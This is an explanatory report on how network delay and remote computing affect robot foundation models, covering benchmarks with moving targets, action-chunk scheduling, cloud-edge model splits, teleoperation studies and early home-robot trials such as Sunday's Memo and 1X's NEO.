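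To test the effect of distance, the researchers added an artificial network delay to the DGX Spark, averaging 10 ms each way with a standard deviation of 15 ms. The handover's success rate fell from 80% to 70%. With twenty trials per condition, as in the main comparison, that is a drop from 16 successes to 14. Even if the delay had no effect, two sets of twenty trials would differ by two or more successes over half the time. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of 37 percentage points to a gain of 17. Reliably detecting a true loss of ten points would take about 300 trials per condition.

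The other handover results also cast doubt on whether so short a delay lowered the success rate. The Thor took 84 ms longer than the A100 to compute each chunk and succeeded just as often, so an extra 20 ms per round trip should hardly matter. It might matter if the Spark was already close to its limit, or if the jitter caused the drop. With the A100 in place of the Spark and the same added delay, the success rate was 80% again. *Offload or Overload* attributes this to the faster processor making up for the slower network, which is plausible, but the evidence is again a difference of two trials. In the obstacle test, the added delay was accompanied by a larger drop in success, from 100% to 80%, though chance would produce a gap like that about one time in ten. Experiments that vary only the delay, over many more trials, are better suited to measuring its effect.

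### One processor for several robots

A robot's processor is idle much of the time. π0.5 uses it for a few tens of milliseconds, then leaves it idle while the arms move. A server shared by several robots can compute for one while another is moving.

A remote A100 can also process requests from several robots in one batch. It took 63 ms to compute an action chunk for one robot and 158 ms for four at once, compared with 144 ms for one robot on its own Thor. One A100 could therefore replace four Thors with only slightly slower responses. Memory use rose from 7.9 GB to 8.7 GB with batching, while four separate copies of the model would need 31.6 GB. The language model that interprets questions took 1.22 seconds for one request and 1.37 seconds for a batch of four. Batching did not speed up the software that divides images into objects, which took four times as long for four images as for one.

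The main risk is that one robot's urgent job has to wait for another's slow one. When π0.5 shared the A100 with map-building, its chunks took 75% longer under the default scheduling. When both programs ran without limits, they took 230% longer, or about 200 ms per chunk, which is slower than on a Thor. Reserving 90% of the processor for π0.5 cut the increase to 3%, but each map frame then took 261% longer because the mapping software could not use the reserved share even when that share was idle.

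Adamopoulos proposes dividing the work more flexibly in the server software behind the 64-robot test. Interpreting the images and the instruction takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the movements mostly requires reading from memory. The software therefore runs the first step for some robots alongside the second step for others, and adjusts how much of the processor the first step may use. In tests with single models, a server could support on average 1.5 times as many robots this way as when it ran both steps as one job, while still meeting 98% of deadlines.

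Robots in the same building also share wireless capacity. The Microsoft and Berkeley researchers recorded the traffic that the Stretch sent to its server, about 50 Mbps, and replayed it from a growing number of Wi-Fi clients on a well-configured network with no interference from neighbours. The average round-trip time for another, otherwise idle client rose to almost 25 ms, and its standard deviation rose to as much as 50 ms. The average is close to the artificial delay in the handover test, but the jitter is much worse.

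### Microsoft's conclusion and the Thor

Microsoft Research's *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (2026) presents the company's case to a wider public. Microsoft also circulated this post as *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?*, and it shares at least two authors with the study. According to its summary, moving AI off the robot can improve task success and efficiency and make more advanced models usable. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells cloud computing, but that is no reason to distrust the measurements, many of which count against offloading. The study concludes that no single place for the computing suits every robot.

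The Thor result weakens the claim that offloading improves task success. On the handover, the Thor, which fits inside a robot, did as well as the A100, a data-centre processor reached over a nearly ideal network. Offloading gave a large improvement only over the AGX Orin, and a designer could get the same improvement by fitting a Thor, which draws only slightly more power. With only twenty trials on each, however, the true success rates of the Thor and the A100 could differ by up to about 25 percentage points in either direction.

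Measured speed also depends on the model and the software. π0.5 took 144 ms on a Thor, almost three times as long as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* reports for its predecessor, π0, on the same chip. Adamopoulos compared a Thor limited to 70 watts with two newer server processors that the robot reached over Wi-Fi 7. The Thor took up to three times as long as the servers, even when their times included the network delay. But a slower response does not necessarily make the robot less successful. For the handover, 144 ms was fast enough but 440 ms was not, so a designer has to find the longest acceptable delay for each task.

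For models of this size, battery life and the ability to share processors are stronger reasons for offloading than accuracy. The battery argument applies equally to the Thor and the AGX Orin, and robots in a mostly idle fleet can share remote processors instead of each carrying a powerful one. But offloading requires a network that can carry the video without long interruptions.

### A remote frontier model in an unfamiliar kitchen

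Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, are available only through their maker's servers. OpenAI released Astra, a general model with no special training for robots, on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Later that month, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used Astra to control a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen that was new to the system.

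The researchers, from Caltech and Stanford, first told the robot to explore. Astra chose where it should go and look, while the robot collected video, laser scans and a record of its own positions. Astra used these to build a simulated copy of the kitchen. The researchers then gave the robot everyday requests. In one, a person who had forgotten their medicine asked the robot to fetch it and to throw out "the bad carton" on the way. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, which HomeBody located from images saved during exploration. The robot opened the drawer with its right hand, gave the person the medicine, and disposed of the carton with its left.

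Many humanoids have a VLA model between the model that plans and the controller that moves the body, but Huh and colleagues left it out. Astra picks from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. It gives the skill a target and receives the outcome, so it can change its plan if a grasp fails. The remote model mainly works out which carton the person means, keeps track of what is behind a closed drawer, and decides what to do first.

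Astra's decisions came from OpenAI's servers, while separate programs carried out the skills. Other projects with the G1 divide the work in similar ways. In *ATLAS* (2026), the robot's own computer controls its movements, an external PC interprets the images, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 acts as the agent. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), Astra only marks a destination on an overhead map, a conventional planner works out the route, and Unitree's software controls the walking. *TANGO* (2026) runs its VLA model on a server, which receives the robot's camera images after about 20 ms, and handles fast body control separately. With this kind of division, a robot that loses its connection should not fall over. It would probably finish its current skill and then stand still, possibly holding a carton, until it received the next decision.

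The arrangement is slow, however. ifeng's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), a Chinese news report on HomeBody, says that the videos are heavily sped up and that the tasks took a long time. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports on tests in which Astra controlled a robot arm directly, without ready-made skills. Astra put blocks in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but a single answer took 18.56 seconds, and putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. At that speed, the model could not correct a grasp in progress, though it could choose the next skill. Huxiu also reports that when Astra vetted the movements that a VLA model proposed, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining.

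HomeBody's two filmed tasks show that the robot can do such work, but not how often it succeeds. Simulated tests can measure success rates but may miss the effects of delays. *LIVIN* (2026), which tests Astra on a simulated G1 in digital copies of real homes, pauses the simulation while the model computes, whereas a pan in a real kitchen would keep heating during that time.

### The same humanoid with a computer on its back

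Apple researchers took the opposite approach with the same model of robot. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abduweili and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, HALO, in which a G1 carries a Mac mini, a small desktop computer with 64 GB of memory, in a case on its back. A language model that can also interpret images runs on the Mac mini and picks the next subtask every two seconds. A second model on the same machine plans the whole body's motion for the next five seconds, and updates that plan about three times a second. The G1's built-in Jetson Orin NX turns the plan into joint commands 50 times a second, using a depth camera to adjust to the real position of a chair or table. HALO works without an internet connection by default, but it can send requests to a cloud model when it needs stronger reasoning.

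Hu and colleagues tested a robot on six skills in six real homes that it had never seen or mapped: walking to an object, sitting on a chair, sidestepping through a half-open door, crouching, crawling under a table and pushing a box. The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 trials. In one further real-world setting, it completed 21 of 30 attempts to combine two or three skills. In three of the five failures on the longest sequence, the robot came out of its crouch facing away from the box and never found it again. A faster processor would not have prevented these failures. The researchers suggest teaching the robot to turn and search.

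HALO's results show that a humanoid can see, plan and move through an unfamiliar home with no remote computer. They don't show that a Mac mini could replace Astra, because HALO's on-board language model has to turn each request into a series of commands from a list of only ten, such as "push box", and nothing in the tests was as open-ended as the request for forgotten medicine. Apple, which sells the Mac mini, also has a commercial interest in the results.

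Even when all the computing is on board, the robot has to follow its old plan while the computer prepares the next one, as with action chunks. Each new plan begins with the half-second of movement the robot is already committed to, which avoids a jolt at the changeover. In simulated tests of sitting down, HALO succeeded 84% of the time with this method and 24% without it.

HALO also needed a data centre before the robot could be used. Generating the training data took 48 hours on 250 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and training the model that plans the movements took 64 of the newer B200s. Adding a new skill would require more data generation and training, but the robot could still use its existing skills without an internet connection.

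## Experiments on how delay changes task success

To measure the effect of delay, researchers keep the robot, model and task the same and lengthen only the time between a camera image and the movement based on it. Computing time and network time affect the arm in the same way, so *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls their sum "inference delay". In simulation, researchers can set this delay to any value and run hundreds of trials, compared with twenty per condition in the handover test.

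### Moving targets

Most simulated tests of household skills reveal little about delay because only the robot moves. If a plate stays where it is, a slow robot still reaches it, just later. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes four tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated test, and makes one object in each task move steadily around a closed path. In the release task, the robot drops a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket. In the set-down task, it places a bowl on a moving plate. In the grasping task, it picks up a bowl from a moving cabinet and puts it on a stationary plate. In the fourth task, it pulls open a drawer while the whole cabinet moves.

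The researchers tested three VLA models: π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2. Delays ranged from 0 to 250 ms and target speeds from almost zero to 0.2 m/s. Each success rate was based on 200 trials. The robot moved in steps of 50 ms and normally executed five movements from each action chunk.

When the targets were almost at rest, 200 ms of delay changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When they moved at 0.1 m/s, less than a tenth of walking pace, 100 ms of delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in set-down and from 86.5% to 74.0% in grasping. With 200 trials per condition, the true loss is probably 22 to 40 percentage points for set-down and 5 to 20 for grasping, so chance does not plausibly explain either.

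### Stale images and pauses

In these trials the robot stopped and waited for each new chunk, and delay hurt its performance in two ways. By the time the arm moved, the target had left the place where the camera recorded it. The arm also kept stopping while the target moved on.

The harm from a stale image depends on the margin for error. The bowl must land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, while the cheese packet's basket is 12.2 cm wide, which allows 6.1 cm on either side of its centre. A target moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm during an extra 200 ms of delay, which is two-thirds of the bowl's margin and a third of the cheese packet's.

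Pauses matter most when the arm has to keep up with a moving target. The models learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, so the arm moves at about the same speed however fast the target moves. In the release task, waiting 200 ms for each chunk reduced the arm's average approach speed by 34%, and the arm lagged behind the moving basket. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, describes a typical case in which a chunk takes 150 ms to compute and the robot moves in 50 ms steps. The robot stands still for three steps after every eight it takes, or 27% of the time.

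Success fell at the step involving the moving object. With 200 ms of delay, π0.5 still picked up the stationary cheese every time, but the share of dropped cheese packets that landed in the basket fell from 80% to 58%. The test was lenient in that Wen and colleagues extended the time limit by the length of the pauses, so no robot failed merely from waiting too long.

### Three ways to schedule the computing

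A robot can request its next chunk earlier or later. Let H be the number of movements that it executes from each chunk, and L the delay in control steps. Wen and colleagues compare three schedules:

- Waiting, or synchronous execution. The robot executes H movements, takes a new image and stands still for L steps. The first movement of the new chunk comes L steps after the image and the last comes L + H − 1 steps after it, so the average age of the image is (H−1)/2 + L.
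- Lazy asynchronous execution. The robot sends its request when L movements remain and skips the first L movements of the new chunk, as in *VLA-ULAP*. The average age is the same as with waiting, but the arm never stops.
- Continuous asynchronous execution. The robot sends a new request as soon as the previous answer arrives. Each chunk is then in use for only L steps before the next replaces it, which makes the average age (3L−1)/2.

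With a delay of 100 ms (L = 2) and H = 5, the average age is four steps, or 200 ms, if the robot waits. If it computes continuously, the average is two and a half steps, or 125 ms. A target at 0.1 m/s moves 2 cm in the first case and 1.25 cm in the second. The same formulas give the following values for other delays:

| Delay | Average age of image, waiting or lazy | Average age of image, continuous |
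|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms (target moves 1.5 cm) | 50 ms (0.5 cm) |
| 100 ms | 200 ms (2 cm) | 125 ms (1.25 cm) |
| 150 ms | 250 ms (2.5 cm) | 200 ms (2 cm) |
| 200 ms | 300 ms (3 cm) | 275 ms (2.75 cm) |
| 250 ms | 350 ms (3.5 cm) | 350 ms (3.5 cm) |

Averages understate how much delay affects precise work. With 100 ms of delay, a robot that waits for each chunk of movements bases the last movement in the chunk on an image that is 300 ms old. By then the plate has moved 3 cm, which is the entire margin of error for placing the bowl.

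A robot that executes five movements per image would act on images that were 100 ms old on average, even if its computer were instantaneous. A robot that computes continuously with a 50 ms delay does better. In the set-down task, with the plate moving at 0.125 m/s, computing continuously with this delay raised success from 51.5% to 70.0%.

The lazy schedule helps separate the two causes of failure because it removes the pauses but leaves the average age of the images unchanged. In the release task at 0.1 m/s with 200 ms of delay, switching from waiting to the lazy schedule raised π0.5's success from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57% to 92%, so the pauses had caused much of the loss. In set-down and grasping, where stale images matter more, neither asynchronous schedule reliably made up for a delay of 200 ms.

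Fresher images require more computing. With L = 2 and H = 5, a robot sends about three requests a second on the waiting schedule, four on the lazy schedule and ten on the continuous schedule. A shared server could therefore support less than a third as many robots on the continuous schedule as on the waiting one.

### Predicting success from delay

Delay makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues therefore express its effect as a factor λ that multiplies the target's speed:

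λ = 1 + a × (s − s₀)/s₀ + b × I/H

Here s is the average age of the images, s₀ is the average age for a waiting robot with no delay, and I is the number of steps the robot stands still per H movements. The constants a and b measure sensitivity to stale images and to pauses, respectively, and the researchers fitted them separately for each model and task. For π0.5 in set-down, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. With 100 ms of delay and a robot that waits, s is 4, s₀ is 2 and I is 2, so λ is about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then about as difficult as one moving at 0.146 m/s without delay. With continuous computing, λ is 1.08.

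When the researchers predicted results for delays left out of the fit, the typical error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. The formula works badly for GR00T. One of the formula's constants for GR00T on set-down is −1, which would mean older images help. GR00T succeeded in only 56% of set-down trials even with no delay and the plate almost at rest, apparently because the plate started in unfamiliar places. This weakness makes the effect of delay hard to see.

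The researchers also used the formula to choose a schedule for each of four computing arrangements. They then measured the results in simulated set-down, with the plate at 0.075 m/s:

| Computer and connection | Delay | Chosen schedule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, on board | 73 ms | Continuous | 84.5% |
| RTX 4090 over Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | Continuous | 95.0% |
| Shared H100 over 5G, five requests a second | 43 ms | Between lazy and continuous | 82.0% |
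| H100 in a distant data centre | 218 ms | Lazy | 41.5% |

The shared H100 answered sooner than the Thor, but the limit on requests cancelled the advantage. The distant H100 is a much faster processor than the Thor, yet tasks succeeded half as often with it. The difference between the Thor and the nearby RTX 4090 is less certain, because the simulation rounded delays up to whole steps, treating 73 ms as 100 ms and 38 ms as 50 ms, which widened the gap. The network delays were fixed estimates of 5 ms for Wi-Fi, 25 ms for 5G and 200 ms for the distant data centre.

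### A second simulator and a real arm

Results from one simulator may depend on how it handles contact and friction, so Wen and colleagues repeated two tasks in Nvidia's Isaac Sim with another model, DynamicVLA. Although DynamicVLA was trained on moving objects, a delay of 240 ms still lowered the target speed at which half the attempts succeeded, from 0.21 to 0.13 m/s for release and from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s for grasping.

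DynamicVLA's grasping suffered mainly from pauses, whereas π0.5's had suffered mainly from stale images, so the main cause depends on the model as well as the task. With slow targets, continuous computing also made release worse. When the box was almost at rest and the delay was 120 ms, the robot succeeded in 73% of trials with the continuous schedule and 99.5% with the lazy one. In most of the failures, it dropped the can too early.

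The real-world test used MolmoAct2 on an SO-101 arm. A motor pulled a small bag, a case, a bowl or a plate along a 30 cm track with a transparent wire. The shortest delay was 267 ms, since the model alone typically took 209 ms. When the targets were stationary, the robot succeeded in every trial at every delay. When the small bag moved at 0.02 m/s, raising the delay from 267 to 467 ms cut successful grasps from three in five to none. When the bowl moved at 0.05 m/s and the delay was 267 ms, the robot dropped the bag into it in two of five trials when it waited, in four with the lazy schedule and in all five with the continuous schedule.

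Five trials per condition prove little on their own. Even if the schedule made no difference, a gap as wide as two out of five versus five out of five would occur about one time in six. The results from the real arm are still useful evidence because they show an effect in the same direction as thousands of simulated trials.

### Keeping successive chunks consistent

A robot that computes its next chunk of actions while it moves can have trouble when it switches chunks. If the old chunk takes the hand over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, either route would work, but switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two sends the hand into the obstacle. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced real-time chunking to prevent this.

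The method treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part that software must fill in to match the rest. If a chunk has 16 movements and takes four steps to compute, the robot will execute the next four movements of the old chunk in the meantime, so the algorithm fixes those four as the start of the new chunk. It steers the next seven towards the old chunk's remaining movements, which the robot can still change, strongly at first and then less and less. It generates the last five from scratch. The method requires no retraining and works with models such as π0.5 that refine random numbers into movements over several passes, because the algorithm can apply a correction at each pass.

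Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on a two-armed robot. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, folding laundry and putting dishes in a sink. The model ran on a server on the local network, and the researchers added 0, 100 or 200 ms of delay. They ran 480 trials, ten for each combination of task, method and delay, and measured the share of the task that the robot completed per unit of time. This rate fell steadily as delay grew when the robot waited for the model, but did not fall with real-time chunking. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so badly at 100 ms that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

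This is compatible with the results for moving targets, because matches, cables and dishes mostly stay put until the robot moves them, so an old image of them remains accurate. Real-time chunking makes the motion consistent but does not update the image a chunk is based on. It also takes extra computing, which adds delay. Black and colleagues measured 97 ms per chunk with it and 76 ms without, and in Chen's implementation it increased computing time by a factor of about 1.8. A later version, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), instead trains the model to continue from movements that are already fixed.

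Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested this later version on four tasks in which things do move: balancing a ball on a plate, picking a block off a turntable, taking an object from another robot's hand, and kicking a ball past a moving defender. The delay was 67 ms for the turntable task and 167 ms for the others. A robot that paused between chunks succeeded in 50 of 120 trials, and one using real-time chunking succeeded in 72.

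The Stanford researchers then added a small, fast model that adjusts each chunk to the latest image just before the robot executes it. After at most ten minutes of trial-and-error practice on each task, this robot succeeded in 116 of 120 trials. A robot with similar practice and real-time chunking, but no last-moment adjustment, succeeded in 100, so much of the gain came from the practice. The difference of 16 successes is a better estimate of how much the fresh image helped.

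### A remote backbone with a local camera view

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (August 2026) applies a similar idea across a network. Its system, CloudEdgeVLA, splits one model into two parts. A remote backbone with seven billion parameters turns images and the instruction into a numerical summary of the task. A small local module combines the latest summary with a current camera image to produce the movements. The module reuses each summary until a new one arrives, so it never waits for the backbone.

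For each moment in a demonstration, the researchers trained the system with both a current image and one up to 20 steps old, and required the same correct movement in both cases. This encourages the backbone to encode information that stays valid for a while, such as which object to move and where. The local module handles whatever may have changed since.

In simulation, the researchers drew each delay at random from 1 to 40 steps, up to twice the longest delay in training. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 64 to 78% of trials, depending on the group of tasks. VLASH, a method that predicts where the robot itself will be when the next chunk takes effect, succeeded in at most 6.4%.

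In a separate test on one group of tasks, with delays of up to ten steps, either of CloudEdgeVLA's two changes alone recovered most of the success lost to delay. The ordinary model on which it is based succeeded in 3.6% of trials. The rate was 80.6% with only training on old images, 84.6% with only the local camera view, and 94.2% with both.

The ordinary model did badly even though these scenes were static, whereas delay had hardly affected success with near-static targets in VLALagBench. This is probably because the robot in VLALagBench either stood still while it waited or skipped movements whose time had passed. Here the ordinary model received old images with no such correction, so its commands suited a position that the arm had already left.

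The researchers also had a real arm put a toy bear in a box. In the moving trials, they shifted the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. Each percentage in the table rests on ten trials:

| Added round-trip time | CloudEdgeVLA, static / moving | VLASH, static / moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 90% / 90% | 60% / 30% |
| 1,000 ms | 80% / 70% | 0% / 0% |

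At 1,000 ms, the difference between the methods is too large to be chance. The effect of delay on CloudEdgeVLA is much less certain. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 44% to 97%, so the apparent fall from 100% to 80% may not be real. The "cloud" was a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card and an artificially delayed connection, and the local module ran on a workstation with an RTX 5080, a powerful desktop card that many small robots could not carry. The researchers also warn that even the summary of the task can become wrong during a long disconnection, and that the robot would then need a local fallback.

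### People who control robots through a delay

Human operators also have to act on old images, a problem engineers studied long before VLA models existed. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) inserted a delay between an operator's controls and a remote manipulator. Most operators spontaneously began to move and wait, stopping after each short movement until they could see its result. Completion time under delay then depended on how much an operator could do before needing to look again, and Ferrell could predict it accurately from trials without delay. If a task takes ten such moves, for example, each second of delay adds roughly ten seconds to the completion time.

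Moving and waiting keeps operators accurate but slows them down, so it can hide part of the harm from delay. In the path-following tests of *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, which used delays of up to 2.5 seconds, people began to move and pause in early trials, so the researchers imposed a pace and a time limit to prevent it.

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), operators moved a simulated robot hand to a 2 cm target as quickly as they could, with ten trials per condition. The task took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 ms and 62 seconds with 800 ms. The extra time was about 65 times the added delay at 200 ms and 61 times at 800 ms. Similar ratios would be expected if operators alternated between moving and waiting, with about sixty waits per attempt, though ten trials allow only a rough estimate.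 Reducing the total delay below about 100 ms brought little improvement.

The network is only one source of this delay. The same study found that some software filters used to smooth the operator's movements take less than 0.01 ms to compute but make the robot lag by more than 200 ms at certain speeds of motion, a lag that a faster connection would not remove.

Delay may also affect robots that later work without an operator, because many vision-language-action (VLA) models learn from recordings of teleoperation. When researchers trained one such model, π0.5, on demonstrations that contained detours, the robot reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. Delay makes operators overshoot and correct themselves, so a poor connection during recording could teach a robot inefficient movements, even if it later does all its computing on board.

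Driving seems to tolerate somewhat more delay than precise handling. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers steer a simulated wheeled robot along a route with a joystick. The delay in their commands ranged from 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. As it grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. When each delay was compared with the next, the first statistically significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 ms. Brain recordings showed a change at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 ms.

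Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, partly because speed did not differ significantly between 400 and 500 ms. But a non-significant result with ten people does not show that speed had stopped declining. Performance was already significantly worse at 300 ms, so a 400 ms limit would allow a known loss of accuracy.

According to *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019), a surgical service reported 21 remote keyhole operations in 2005, over 400 km with delays of 135 to 140 ms. Trained people can therefore do delicate work at that delay, although 21 operations are too few to reveal much about rare complications. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), participants' perceptions did not differ significantly between a local robot and one some 10,000 km away. Most participants were bachelor's students, and the researchers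 acknowledge that the task may have been too simple to reveal a difference.

According to the 2019 surgical paper, Ferrell and his colleague Thomas Sheridan developed supervisory control as an early answer to long delays. The person sets goals and the machine carries out the movements. Remote assistance follows the same principle, so a one-second delay hardly matters to someone who only has to approve the next step.

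### From fixed delays to real networks

Nearly all these experiments used a link that worked throughout, with a delay that was fixed or came from a known range. The result most likely to apply elsewhere is the relation between delay, the target's speed and the margin for error. A designer who knows all three can estimate whether a robot will miss. Moving while computing and using a current local image should also help on many real networks. The exact percentages and the thresholds of 100 or 300 ms probably will not carry over, because they depend on the model, the task and the people tested.

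A system can make varying delay constant, but this increases the average delay. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) describes systems that estimate an upper limit on delay from network statistics and then imitate a link that is always that slow. If replies take between 20 and 200 ms and average 60 ms, such a system makes every reply take 200 ms. In VLALagBench's terms, L rises from 2 for an average reply to 4 for every reply, and the average age of a waiting robot's images rises from 200 to 300 ms.

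Real-time chunking assumes that the next delay will be as long as the longest in a short record of recent delays. If a reply takes longer than that, the robot executes more of the old chunk than the algorithm had fixed, and the arm can jerk again when it switches to the new one. In the tests with π0.5, a chunk contained 50 movements of 20 ms each, so it covered one second from when the image was taken. An outage longer than that leaves the arm with nothing to execute.

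Even studies of wireless links simplify how connections change over time. *Wireless Edge-Assisted Adaptive Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action Models in Physical AI* (Temiz and Erol-Kantarci, 2026) simulates how walls and reflections affect indoor radio, and sets a deadline of 200 ms per chunk. But it holds the connection's speed fixed throughout each task, keeps the robot in one place while it works, and lets only one robot transmit at a time. The simulation can therefore help decide where a task should start, but it can't show what happens if someone closes a metal door halfway through. The random delays in the CloudEdgeVLA simulation are closer to those of a real network, though they don't reproduce a long run of lost messages.

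A human operator can still work by making a move and waiting for its result when delay varies, as long as the video eventually shows that result. If the link drops, the video freezes. A frozen picture of a motionless arm looks just like a live one, so the operator may send a second command before the first has taken effect. Displaying the age of each video frame would let the operator distinguish frozen video from live video.

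## Home robots in use: weak Wi-Fi, outages and closed services

A home connection is rarely as steady as the links in most of those experiments. The router may be two walls away from the laundry, and the neighbours' video calls compete for the same channels. Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, makes Memo, a wheeled robot with two arms that folds clothes. In July 2026 the company moved Memo's control model onto the robot's own computer because network jitter had become a dominant cause of failure in unfamiliar homes. Potts and Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, describe laboratory tests, but such tests reveal little about this problem because the researchers control the network.

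### Why Memo's network problem appeared late

Network failures are hard to notice in a robot that often fails for other reasons. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), Sunday's account of Memo's current model, illustrates this. Sunday trained several versions of the model with different amounts of broad pretraining on recordings of people doing chores, then tested each in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. The version with no pretraining folded successfully in 96% of trials in familiar surroundings but only 14% in unfamiliar ones. The version with all the pretraining data succeeded every time in both. Each figure is based on 50 trials.

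Suppose that poor Wi-Fi causes one in 50 folding attempts to fail in unfamiliar homes. The weakest version would still fail 43 times in 50 for other reasons, so an engineer looking for the cause would study its grasps. With the strongest version, the network failure would be the only one left, even if the connection had not become any worse.

Testing at the company's own premises can also hide problems with weak Wi-Fi, because the staff choose the router and where to put it. A human operator hides them too by pausing until the video catches up, whereas a robot controlled by a model may run out of movements partway through folding a shirt. A robot working alone also has nobody nearby to restart it.

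The longer a task takes, the more likely a rare network delay is to disrupt it. In Sunday's July tests, a successful fold took 2 minutes and 19 seconds on average, so a basket of 15 garments would take about 35 minutes. A robot that requested new movements from a server twice a second would send over 4,000 requests per basket. If one reply in 10,000 were late enough to spoil a fold, about a third of baskets would include at least one spoiled fold.

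In the main July evaluation, Memo folded the garment and stacked it without help in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). One annotator graded each attempt and a second reviewed the grade, using criteria that Sunday had fixed beforehand. Socks, bras and underwear were excluded. The company posted video of every attempt, which is much more than most robot makers offer. It broke the results down by garment, starting position and bed-sheet colour, but not by home or connection quality. The preview doesn't mention Wi-Fi or give the causes of the seven failures. Readers therefore can't tell from the 99.1% how much moving the model on board helped. To show that, Sunday would have to publish results for the same model in the same homes, with the computing on board in some trials and remote in others.

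### Twenty homes

Sunday put its robot Memo into customers' homes in the autumn. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports the results the company announced on 4 December. Over several weeks in 20 unfamiliar homes, Memo carried out 121 folding missions and handled 1,860 garments. People teleoperated it for 0.2% of the task time, stepping in for less than three minutes on average. Sunday reported no hardware failures. The households came from a waiting list of applicants, and laundry was the only chore Sunday listed for the trial. Memo is not yet on general sale.

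The 99.8% is a share of time, not of successful folds or missions. If each garment took as long as in July, Memo would have worked for about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is about nine minutes. Interventions averaged under three minutes, so there would have been at least three. If those three occurred in separate missions, 2.5% of missions needed help, over ten times the 0.2% share of time. Shorter interventions would mean there were more of them. A badly folded shirt would lower the 99.8% only if an operator stepped in to fix it.

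This measure is especially poor at capturing network failures. Teleoperation needs a working connection, so a remote operator cannot rescue a robot that has lost its connection. If Memo stood still for ten minutes during an outage, and Sunday counted the wait as task time, those ten minutes would raise the share of time without teleoperation. Sunday published no count of lost connections, late messages or missions that the network interrupted. Twenty homes is also a small sample, so even if the network had caused no trouble in any of them, it could still cause trouble in up to about 14% of similar homes.

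Memo still uses a connection for several things. Sunday updated the software about once a week during the trial, so the results come from several slightly different versions of the robot. Households used an app to choose how Memo should sort and stack their clothes. Early on, people couldn't tell what Memo would do after they gave it an instruction, so Sunday added a live display of its current task and progress to the app. People started 77% of missions by voice at first, and 91% within a week. It is unclear whether Memo interprets speech on board, but it also has physical buttons, which should work without Wi-Fi.

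Running the model on the robot limits the model's size. Sunday designed the sensors, computer and model together and compressed the model's calculations so that a larger model would fit on the same processor. A company takes on this work when it stops relying on a data centre, and the work probably makes more sense for a robot with one well-defined chore than for one that has to answer any request.

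### NEO and its remote operators

A robot with its control model on board still needs a network connection when a person elsewhere controls it. In October 2025, the company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to The Robot Report, NEO was to open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day in a home. For a chore it did not know, the owner could book a 1X employee to guide it, and the robot would learn from the session. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes this "Expert Mode", in which the owner lists the harder tasks and chooses the times, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls NEO to do them.

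At launch, the operators did nearly everything that a buyer would notice. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO on several household tasks, it did none of them autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, 1X announced a new model that it said would let NEO attempt any request, including tasks with unfamiliar objects (1X, 2026). Six months later, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected operators to control the first robots in American homes, with deliveries due at the end of the year. In August, *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) also said the first deliveries would come later in the year and noted that such robots had not yet proved reliable in real homes. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described NEO as on sale and controlled by an operator.

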